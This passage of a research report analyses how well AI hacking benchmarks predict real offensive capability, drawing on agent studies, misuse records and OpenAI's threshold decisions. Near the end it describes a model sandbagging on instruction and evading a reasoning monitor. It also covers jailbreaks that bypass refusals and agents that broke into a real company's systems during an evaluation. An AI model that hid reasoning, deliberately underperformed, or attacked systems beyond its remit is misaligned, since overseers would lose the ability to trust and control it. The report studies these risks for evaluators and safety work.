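An older experiment suggests how much that help matters. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested five AI agents on 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. When given details of the vulnerability, the agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of them. Without those details, no agent found a vulnerability on more than 5% of the tasks. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones would do better.

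AISLE's results support the narrower claim that models released before Mythos Preview could identify some serious flaws when directed to the right code. That doesn't contradict Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures exploitation.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, because its agents and human testers attacked the same real network, which had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a large university's computer science department. Ten security professionals each received $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours to work. The agents worked from the same type of machine, and only their first ten hours counted.

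Participants earned points for the technical complexity and severity of each valid vulnerability. The professionals scored between 25.4 and 111.4. A version of ARTEMIS, the research team's scaffold for running several agents at once, used a mixture of models and came second overall with 95.2 points and nine valid vulnerabilities. A version using only GPT-5 scored 53.2, better than half of the professionals.

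The team also compared some of the agents on Cybench. CyAgent is the simpler scaffold developed for that benchmark.

| Agent | Cybench | Valid findings on the network | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |

With GPT-5, the ARTEMIS and CyAgent scaffolds scored 2.7 percentage points apart on Cybench, a difference of one task if the team ran 37. On the network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent, partly because CyAgent stopped in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could work through the whole period by summarising its progress and starting afresh. Cybench's puzzles are short and self-contained, so they barely test this ability.

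In CyAgent, GPT-5 did better than Sonnet 4 on Cybench but four points worse on the network. Each model had only one network run, so that difference could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that Cybench rankings predict which models do better at live work.

Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero because they refused the task, but ARTEMIS ran on the same underlying models without any refusals. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about the models themselves. A developer who had tested only Claude Code might have concluded that its model posed no risk on such a network.

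When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it struggled more with spotting vulnerabilities than with exploiting them, which is consistent with BountyBench's results.

The study has weaknesses as a check on benchmarks. The team that built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring, which favours technically complex attacks. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 led CyAgent by only six valid findings to four. As on AISI's ranges, nobody tried to stop the attackers. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The table also has only three agents, too few for any correlation between the two sets of scores to mean much.

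### Novices with and without AI

An attacker with little skill might gain more from a model than a professional would. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking challenges. Only half had access to AI models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

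Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The study's estimates were generally not statistically significant, and it was too small to detect moderate effects. If half of the participants were novices, the standard error of the difference between novices with and without AI could be as high as 11 points.

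Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of that group needed at least three follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how useful the models were to novices when safeguards were on, whereas developers usually run benchmarks with as few restrictions as possible.

Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The trial's participants had been given eight hours, while the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people running it used no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

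Cybench scores rose steeply over the same period, from 46–49% for GPT-5 in Lin and colleagues' tests to 93% for Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's, so a large increase on a benchmark accompanied a large increase on separate tasks. But the models were newer and also acted on their own, whereas the trial's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice. To separate the effects of these two changes, RAND would have to run the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. One model also benefited from progress that another had left behind on a target, so some of the later successes may have been easier than the earlier ones.

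RAND's challenges are still tests, so they don't measure attacks on real targets. They show whether skill carries over from one set of artificial tasks to a more demanding set, and whether untrained people can make use of that skill.

### Recorded misuse

Records of actual misuse come mainly from the companies whose models the attackers used. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and actual or possible harm.

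The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the increase. Claude's benchmark scores also rose that year, but two periods are far too few to link the two trends.

Several signs that analysts traditionally rely on were weak indicators of a dangerous user. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques used had one of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Whether someone used a chat window, a coding agent or direct access to the model made no measurable difference.

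The strongest sign was using the model to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already broken into. Only 54 accounts did this, and their scores averaged 56.4, against 46.8 overall. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring scheme gives this activity a high weight. Guru and colleagues designed the scores to show which cases deserve attention, and they don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

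The group with the highest score, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it built a scaffold in which Claude carried out long parts of an attack by itself. If organising many steps distinguishes the most dangerous users, cyber ranges should be more relevant to misuse than isolated puzzles. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study can't test it because it doesn't compare accounts by the benchmark scores of the models they used.

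GTG-1002 also shows that models can help with serious attacks even when their test scores are low. It had compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries by November 2025, five months before AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones. The attackers chose their own targets and built a scaffold to suit their purpose, which the model in AISI's test could not do.

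### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards for the evaluation. Siddik treats the companies' accounts as preliminary and notes that they don't establish how often such breaches happen. The incident is strong evidence that models can compromise a real organisation as well as a simulated one, but it can't show whether a model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark is more likely to do so.

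### Why ability and harm can move apart

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and yet no cyber catastrophe followed its release. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't refute the scores:

successful attacks = attempts × share that safeguards let through × success rate against the targets

Suppose 1,000 attackers use an old model, safeguards stop half of them, and 10% of the rest succeed. That makes 50 successful attacks. If a new model succeeds three times as often but only 20 attackers can get access to it, equally good safeguards would leave three successful attacks. A benchmark run without safeguards would correctly measure the model's improvement, even though the number of successful attacks fell by 94%.

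The other factors can matter as much as access. On ExploitGym, safety filters alone cut GPT-5.5's score to zero. Defenders can notice an intruder, or use the same models to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Money matters less than it did, since ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour. But attackers already have cheap methods. Lin and colleagues note that most breaches involve stolen passwords, deceived users, badly configured systems or old, unpatched flaws. If criminals can buy a password, a model that is much better at breaking into a hardened browser may not help them much.

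Most people with access to a capable model don't want to attack anyone, which limits the number of attempts. Some attacks also go undiscovered for a long time, and victims don't always know whether the attacker used AI.

These explanations can be tested only when researchers know how many attempts were made and under what conditions, as in the university study. Otherwise, any month with few incidents could be put down to good defences, and no outcome would count against the scores. If a model with much higher scores did no better in that study than its predecessor, with equal effort and no safeguards blocking it, that would be evidence against the benchmark.

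### What has and hasn't been tested

There is strong evidence that models with high scores can find flaws in real software and break into real networks. There is weaker evidence that a very large rise in scores goes with a large rise in practical ability, mainly because of RAND's two studies. The university study counts against using Cybench to predict how a particular agent will do on a live network, at least when the scaffolds differ.

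Nobody has tested whether ExploitBench, ExploitGym or the newer ranges would be better predictors. It is also unknown whether any benchmark can predict how many attacks will follow a model's release. The first question would be easier to answer. Researchers could repeat the university study with five or more models with widely spread scores, give them all the same scaffold and budget, run each several times, and have people score the findings without knowing which model produced them.

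## Can newer tests be built to stay informative for longer?

Evaluators have tried four ways to make a hacking test last. Each addresses some of the problems that ended earlier tests, at a price.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Contamination | Outsiders can't check the tasks or the grading |
| Regularly refreshed tasks | Contamination, and saturation if the new tasks are harder | Each set is small, and its scores need linking to older ones |
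| Real targets with no planted weakness | Lack of realism, contamination and saturation | Targets are expensive to run, and nobody knows beforehand how hard they are |
| Partial credit | Scores stuck at zero | Graders have to recognise progress, and scores reach the ceiling sooner |

None of the four prevents faulty tasks, and private tests make them harder for outsiders to find.

### Private and refreshed tasks

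A model can't have read the solution to a never-published task in training, but models can still get good enough to solve it. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no model the company had tested could solve any of its private attack scenarios. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench. SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test built on privately written programs, had little room for higher scores when OpenAI first reported it in a system card. With four attempts per task, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

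Private tasks can also be contaminated if they are built from public material. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model depended on memory less than that figure suggests, since in some runs the remembered code only supported a finding it had already made. But cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using remembered code, and in separate tests GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had forbidden it.

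Refreshing a test means replacing its tasks with ones newer than the model's training data, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench. The supply of suitable tasks is limited. OpenAI's set has only 20 vulnerabilities, drawn from three months, so Astra's score of 39% could have a standard error of about 11 points. If OpenAI made another set of the same size and difficulty, Astra's scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

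A refreshed set also goes out of date, because the next model's training data may include write-ups of the vulnerabilities. Using new vulnerabilities may also change the skill that the test measures. During the runs on OpenAI's set, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks, so its score partly reflects its ability to find flaws as well as exploit them.

### FrontierCyber's design

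Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real phones, databases, browsers and other software. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* reports that the company spent six months building it. Each challenge fixes three things:

- the environment, which is the system under attack, with its ordinary defences where possible
- the objective, such as reading a protected file or a phone's contacts
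- the configuration, which covers the model's starting access, tools, information and budget

The model chooses its own route and succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that the system reveals only after the model meets the objective. The grader can therefore confirm success without knowing the route in advance.

Designers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard the task is, but Irregular has to predict the difficulty of a FrontierCyber challenge before any model tries it. It considers the programming language, how readable and exposed the code is, how closely people have examined it, how often they have found flaws in it, the likely number of steps and the strength of the defences. For a phone or router, Irregular starts from the score for the most similar software and adjusts it for the way in, the objective and the device's settings. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard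 and Elite bands.

Irregular also places markers in the systems to detect partial progress. One is an app with a unique name, installed on a phone whose browser shouldn't be able to see which apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. This marker works only if the model includes the name in its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

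Automatic checks confirm full solutions. Experts interpret partial ones, helped by an AI grader that Irregular calibrates against their judgements.

Real software changes, so Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot that records the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. For a fair comparison, Irregular says that models should also run on the same snapshot at the same time, because a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. For models without internet access, the date of the training data probably matters more than the date of the run, since a newly published flaw can help such a model only if the training data describes it.

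Using real targets has other drawbacks. The physical devices need racks and reliable resets, and Irregular has to report each new flaw to the vendor. Once the vendor publishes it, the challenge no longer tests the discovery of an unknown flaw in the same way. Because better models find flaws sooner, they also shorten the time the test stays useful.

Even experts can get the configuration wrong. In a separate OpenAI assessment, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, and the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version.

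### Did the predicted difficulties hold?

Irregular published success rates by band for two models on the same snapshot. OpenAI gives the number of Elite challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

If the predictions had worked as intended, success rates would have fallen from each band to the next. Sol's rates barely changed from Easy to Hard. Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on Medium ones, but its success rate rose again on Hard ones.

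The Medium and Hard bands may be small enough for chance to explain the reversal between them. Irregular doesn't give the sizes of the bands, but they can be estimated from the 226 challenges and the 34 and 86 solutions. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, only 35, 43 or 49 Easy challenges fit the published figures. One possible combination is 43 Easy, 106 Medium and 70 Hard. Astra would then have solved 32 Medium challenges and 27 Hard ones, and the 95% interval for the difference between its success rates would run from 6 points lower on Hard to 23 points higher.

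So the Hard challenges may really be slightly harder for Astra than the Medium ones, but chance doesn't explain why the gap is so small. If Astra's true success rate on Hard challenges were half its rate on Medium ones, a gap this small would be very unlikely.

With only seven Elite challenges, a model could score zero by chance. A model with a 30% success rate, which is Astra's rate on Medium challenges, would fail all seven about 8% of the time. The two zeros are consistent with the Elite band being harder, but they don't show how much harder.

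The choice of targets could also have made the difficulty bands less distinct. FrontierCyber mixes current software with older versions whose flaws are already public. If more of the Hard challenges use known flaws, they may be easier for a model than their ratings suggest. Irregular labels which group each challenge belongs to, so it could check this by publishing the two groups' results separately.

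Another possibility is that the predictions partly measure what is hard for people. Irregular designed SOLVE, its general scheme for scoring difficulty, to give a challenge the same score whether a human or an AI attempts it. But Irregular described the Easy challenges in an earlier set as solvable by practitioners with limited experience. FrontierCyber's predictions use how readable the code is and how much scrutiny it has already had, which may affect a model less than a person. This is plausible for readability, since Astra scored 88% on SRE-Bench, where the model gets no source code.

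The jump on Easy challenges, from 14% to 63%, still needs explaining. Many of these challenges might involve similar targets, so one new ability could let a model solve a whole group. If so, the bands contain fewer independent challenges than their sizes suggest, and chance could have a larger effect.

Irregular doesn't comment on the order of the bands in its assessment of Astra. When it described the benchmark earlier, it warned that individual predictions can be wrong and said evaluators should compare predicted difficulty with results across the whole suite. Given these results, forecasters shouldn't treat "solves Hard challenges" as a sign of greater ability than "solves Medium challenges". Astra's lead in the total number solved doesn't depend on the predictions being right.

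Irregular could re-estimate the difficulties from several models' results, as Ho and colleagues do for whole benchmarks. That would work for challenges that some models solve and others don't, but not for the Elite challenges. No model has solved any of those, which is also why evaluators most need a prediction for them.

### Partial credit

Partial credit makes a test useful earlier, but doesn't necessarily keep it informative for longer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage, but 42.4% on ExploitGym, which gives no partial credit. The two tests have different tasks, so partial credit isn't the only reason for the difference.

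It is most useful on challenges that no model finishes. Irregular's published rates don't distinguish an Elite challenge on which Astra found a real flaw from one on which it made no progress. The markers could, and a count of Elite challenges with confirmed progress might already separate Astra from Sol.

Partial credit is easier to score when the route is known, as with the 32 steps of The Last Ones. On an open target, two models may take different routes, and experts have to decide whether finding a flaw on one route deserves as much credit as gaining access on the other.

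*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner et al., 2026) combines partial credit with a low-effort way of making old tasks harder. It puts 40 existing web challenges from public sources into one environment, where a model has to find the targets and decide which to pursue. The model labels its findings by stage, from identifying a service to demonstrating an impact, and an AI grader compares its work with the reference solution.

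Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags, and the other five models found between five and eight. These scores leave plenty of room for improvement but don't separate most of the models, since differences of two or three flags could easily be due to chance. Reusing public challenges also doesn't address contamination.

### An open range with decoys and a defender

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of cyber ranges that anyone can download. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, 36 of them planted. The other part tests post-exploitation, which is what an attacker does after first breaking in. It has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of the machines are on an attack route and the rest are decoys, so a model has to choose where to focus its effort.

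The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks on average over three runs. With the most detailed hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The web result depends strongly on exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Designers could make a later version harder by placing flaws deeper, without inventing a new kind of flaw.

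The room for improvement may be smaller than these scores suggest. Liu and colleagues limited each task to two hours and acknowledge that larger budgets or better tools might raise the results. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web vulnerabilities (28.2%) at least once in three runs, but it found 14 of those in only one run, so it would probably find others with more attempts.

Single runs also gave a different ranking from averages. On post-exploitation, Claude Opus 4.7 came second on the average of three runs but tied for fourth on a single run. (Liu and colleagues excluded 12 trials in which it refused to continue.)

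Some of the networks have honeypots (decoy services that reveal an intruder), and some have an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Models changed their attacks to get past antivirus software, but they also set off the honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. This kind of test can still distinguish two models that both reach the target when one is detected much more often, but only if the scoring counts detections as well as compromised machines.

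AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy, but Zero Energy had no defender who responded, and the changes Mathur reports for its next version don't add one. Irregular describes tests with alarms and monitoring only as a possible extension of FrontierCyber.

Upgrading an AI defender would make the test harder, so scores from before and after the upgrade would not be directly comparable. Evaluators would need to keep the old defender available or rerun older models against the new one.

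### Should the tasks be private or open?

AgentCyberRange is easier to check than FrontierCyber, but its tasks are more likely to end up in training data. Liu and colleagues reported publicly unknown vulnerabilities to the software's developers before including them. In some cases they waited for a fix and used the flaw as a known vulnerability that still had no public exploit. This protects users and gives the first models tested little to memorise, but later models could train on the released dataset.

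Private tests are harder to correct. Outsiders found faulty descriptions in CyberGym because they could read them, and OpenAI improved SEC-bench Pro's grader and reported the problem to its maintainer. AISI and the NCSC both reviewed Zero Energy, which is private, and missed a router error. If it had been public, more people could have looked for the error, though they might still have missed it. A private range can also become too easy even if nobody leaks it. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI said that Zero Energy, which took five months to build, "was solved the first time we used it".

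Outsiders may not know whether two developers ran the same private tasks. OpenAI's results for Astra cover 22 of Irregular's Atomic Challenges, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about another developer's model, describes 40. Without a list of task numbers, readers can't compare the two models' scores on the challenges both attempted.

A test could have an open part and a private part of similar difficulty. Outsiders could check the open tasks and the grading code, and independent experts could inspect the private part under a confidentiality agreement. If older models did equally well on both parts but a new model did much better on the open one, contamination would be a likely reason. This design costs more than either kind of test alone, but it allows outside checks while keeping some tasks secret.

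### Keeping old tasks in new versions

Sol's scores on both ExploitBench sets linked the two. Evaluators can also link two versions of a test by keeping some tasks in both, so they don't have to rerun an old model that may no longer be available.

Suppose model A took the old version and model B takes only the new one. The versions share 40 tasks, of which A solved 16 (40%) and B solves 28 (70%). In log-odds, B's lead is:

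ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.85 + 0.41 ≈ 1.25

B also solves 30% of the new tasks, which is log-odds of −0.85. A was never tested on these tasks, but an evaluator can estimate its score by assuming that B's lead is the same on them. A's log-odds would then be −0.85 − 1.25 = −2.10, or a score of about 11%.

The estimate is too imprecise to be useful if the tests share very few tasks, though. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for A's score is about 5% to 24% with 40 shared tasks, and 2% to 44% with 10. Neither interval includes the uncertainty in B's score on the new tasks.

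The shared tasks also have to be tasks that both models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. The 35 Cybench tasks that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview always solved would be useless for linking versions of a test. Since models keep improving, each new version needs to replace some of its shared tasks, and distant versions then have to be compared through a chain of links between successive versions. After four equally precise links, the standard error is twice that of a single link, which is no better than linking two versions directly with a quarter as many shared tasks.

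Leaks are a bigger danger for shared tasks because those tasks stay in use longest. If B has memorised some of them, the calculation overestimates B's lead and underestimates how well A would have done on the new tasks. Evaluators should check whether B's lead comes from only a few shared tasks, and drop any whose solutions have leaked.

The test conditions have to stay the same too. The updated version of ExploitGym that OpenAI ran has 29 fewer tasks than the original. OpenAI says the update also keeps models offline and stops them from installing software during a run. Even for tasks in both versions, a change in success rate could come from the new restrictions.

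Shared tasks work less well for FrontierCyber. Irregular can preserve an old version of a program, but once its flaws are public, the challenge tests how well a model exploits flaws more than how well it finds them. To measure progress in finding flaws, Irregular would have to rerun older models on each new snapshot.

Linking versions through shared tasks also requires results for each task, but developers usually publish only totals. Zhang and colleagues' Cybench results are available for each of eight models on each of 40 tasks, including the share of subtasks solved, so anyone can recalculate scores for a subset of tasks. For private tests, developers could number the tasks and list which ones each model solved, without revealing what the tasks are.

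## How do benchmark results enter decisions to release a model?

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a developer can't test directly. OpenAI can't tell a model to attack a working power grid and see whether it succeeds, so it gives the model easier tasks and uses the results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Failing an easier task is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model is above.

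### What a failure can rule out

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is above a threshold. They run an easier test, which models above the threshold pass 98% of the time and models below it pass 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is above the threshold falls to

(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.70) ≈ 0.7%

If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.30) ≈ 45%

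If a model fails the test, evaluators can be nearly certain that it lacks the hacking ability in question, but if it passes, the odds that it has the ability are only close to even. The same calculation shows how poor elicitation and saturation affect the test.

| Situation | Models above the threshold that pass | Models below it that pass | Chance of being above after a failure | Chance after a pass |
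|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation | 98% | 30% | 0.7% | 45% |
| Poor elicitation | 60% | 20% | 11% | 43% |
| Saturated test | 98% | 98% | 20% | 20% |

Poor elicitation hardly changes what a pass means, but it makes a failure far less reassuring. On a saturated test, leading models pass whether or not they are dangerous, so a pass doesn't help evaluators judge the danger. The test can still reassure them about a weaker model that fails it.

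A model's failure on a benchmark is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the model failed to show. Kimi K3, for example, did not run its own code using any of ExploitBench's vulnerabilities, but it still completed an attack on a simulated company network.

Refusals can also look like failures. When OpenAI tests knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, it counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On one such test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% as answered and 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI uses the expert baseline of 80% as its warning level, so the model exceeded that level only when refusals were counted as correct.

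A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they aren't evidence that it held back on any hacking test. But they do make a future model's failure on a test weaker evidence that it lacks the skill. Sandbagging doesn't cast doubt on a pass, although contamination or cheating can produce a false one.

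### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do that by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter to attackers.

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High but expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. It also judged the model's successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

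OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity relied on three tests. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches each test to a skill that past severe attacks had required. Professional CTF challenges tested finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench tested consistency, and OpenAI's cyber range tested carrying out an attack from start to finish. OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule High out. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", Fortune (2026) reported.

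GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on the CTF challenges. The table gives the results of the other two tests and separates the range scenarios OpenAI had used before from those it had just added.

| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | – | 87% | 90% |
| Older range scenarios passed, of 11 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| New range scenarios passed, of 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
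| OpenAI's decision | below High | below High | treated as High |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. The card's text doesn't give the pass marks, but if OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench alone, the mark must lie between the two models' scores of 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The standard error of the difference is at least four percentage points, so chance could easily have put the two models on opposite sides of the mark. OpenAI may also have considered other evidence of consistency.

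The range results are a better reason for treating the two models differently. But the older scenarios barely separated GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and more of the difference came from the new ones. A pass also required only one success in 16 trials, so the results show that the model could sometimes complete these attacks, not that it could do so consistently.

Irregular's test results were more mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 72% on narrow vulnerability challenges, while the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, averaged 80%, though the two models used different scaffolds. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. This is some evidence against the first route to High, automating whole attacks. It has little bearing on the second route, because a model could be very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities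 without being able to run a long operation. Either route is enough, so OpenAI's caution was consistent with its own definition.

The High designation had moderate practical consequences. Signed-in users could still use the model's hacking-related abilities by default, but those who often used it for high-risk work had to verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also sent some high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. If the designation was a false alarm, the harm was mostly inconvenience to security researchers.

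### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had decided this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

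On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Either of two conditions is enough:

- the model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems without human intervention
- it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal

Passing easier tests could support the August statement but not the September one. To say that a model has reached a threshold, a developer needs evidence from a task about as hard as the dangerous activity itself. Some of OpenAI's evidence came closer to meeting that standard than the rest.

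| Evidence | What Astra had to do | What the task left out |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | exploit a vulnerability it was given | finding the vulnerability |
| SEC-bench Pro | find vulnerabilities in JavaScript engines | building a full exploit |
| SRE-Bench | work out how compiled programs function | attacking anything |
| Sandbox Bench | find and exploit vulnerabilities, nearly all zero-days | targets that OpenAI relies on as its main line of defence |
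| Expert-led assessments | find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system | a large sample of systems |

In the expert-led assessments, Astra received a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. It could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. OpenAI's experts monitored safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

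These results are much stronger evidence for the first condition than any benchmark score, but they don't fully establish it. The condition refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI describes two successes without saying how many targets it tried. Irregular's FrontierCyber results cover a broader range, with Astra exploiting zero-days in phones, browsers and databases, although Irregular had weakened at least one of those targets. Experts also had to redirect Astra from a weakened browser build to the official release, which arguably counts as human intervention. This seems a minor objection, because an attacker could make the same request without expertise. OpenAI's conclusion looks reasonable, but it required judging how far to generalise from a few targets.

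### What followed for access

OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its hacking abilities restricted. By default, the model completed 2.4% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders, it completed 92% of them and all the requests to find, analyse and patch vulnerabilities. In a separate evaluation of a wider range of advanced hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said that a small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, and that Daybreak Blue would follow.

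The release decision depended on the safeguards as well as the model's abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

Saturation makes ExploitBench less useful for comparing leading models but more useful for testing those safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, and many jailbreaks also make the model less competent. To see how serious a jailbreak is, OpenAI has testers try it on part of ExploitBench and then on the whole benchmark. Previously known jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. Since Astra scores 100% on it without safeguards, lack of ability can't explain that result, as it could on a benchmark that Astra usually fails.

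The result doesn't show that the safeguards are secure. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

### Did OpenAI and Irregular mean the same thing by "hardened"?

Irregular reported that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and both statements appear in the same system card. Evaluators have used the word for quite different levels of protection:

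- OpenAI describes the V8 engine in ExploitBench as hardened because it keeps the protections of an ordinary release, although it runs outside a full browser.
- In OpenAI's expert-led assessment, the hardened browser was eventually the official stable release.
- AISI's Zero Energy is a hardened network in which AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections.
- Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" in its assessment of Astra.

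The browser tests differed in whether the target had a content sandbox, the layer that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Irregular had disabled it, but OpenAI's final target had it, and Astra got through. If an official browser release counts as fully hardened, OpenAI saw the kind of success that Irregular didn't. Differences in resources might explain why, because Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI let Astra work for 41 hours in total with up to 64 helpers.

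Irregular probably had a stricter standard in mind, though. Astra also found a zero-day on a modern, up-to-date phone, which let an app change text messages that it only had permission to read. Irregular evidently didn't count this as a successful attack on a fully hardened target, either because of how the phone was protected or because the attack achieved so little. Under that standard, the two statements are compatible. The Critical definition says "hardened", without "fully", so Irregular's finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision, but it suggests that a stricter reading of "hardened" could have reversed it. Listing the protections that must be switched on would remove most of the ambiguity.

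### Other developers' rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its members' thresholds as of January 2026. Developers revise these thresholds, so the current wording may differ.

| Developer | What a model would have to do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
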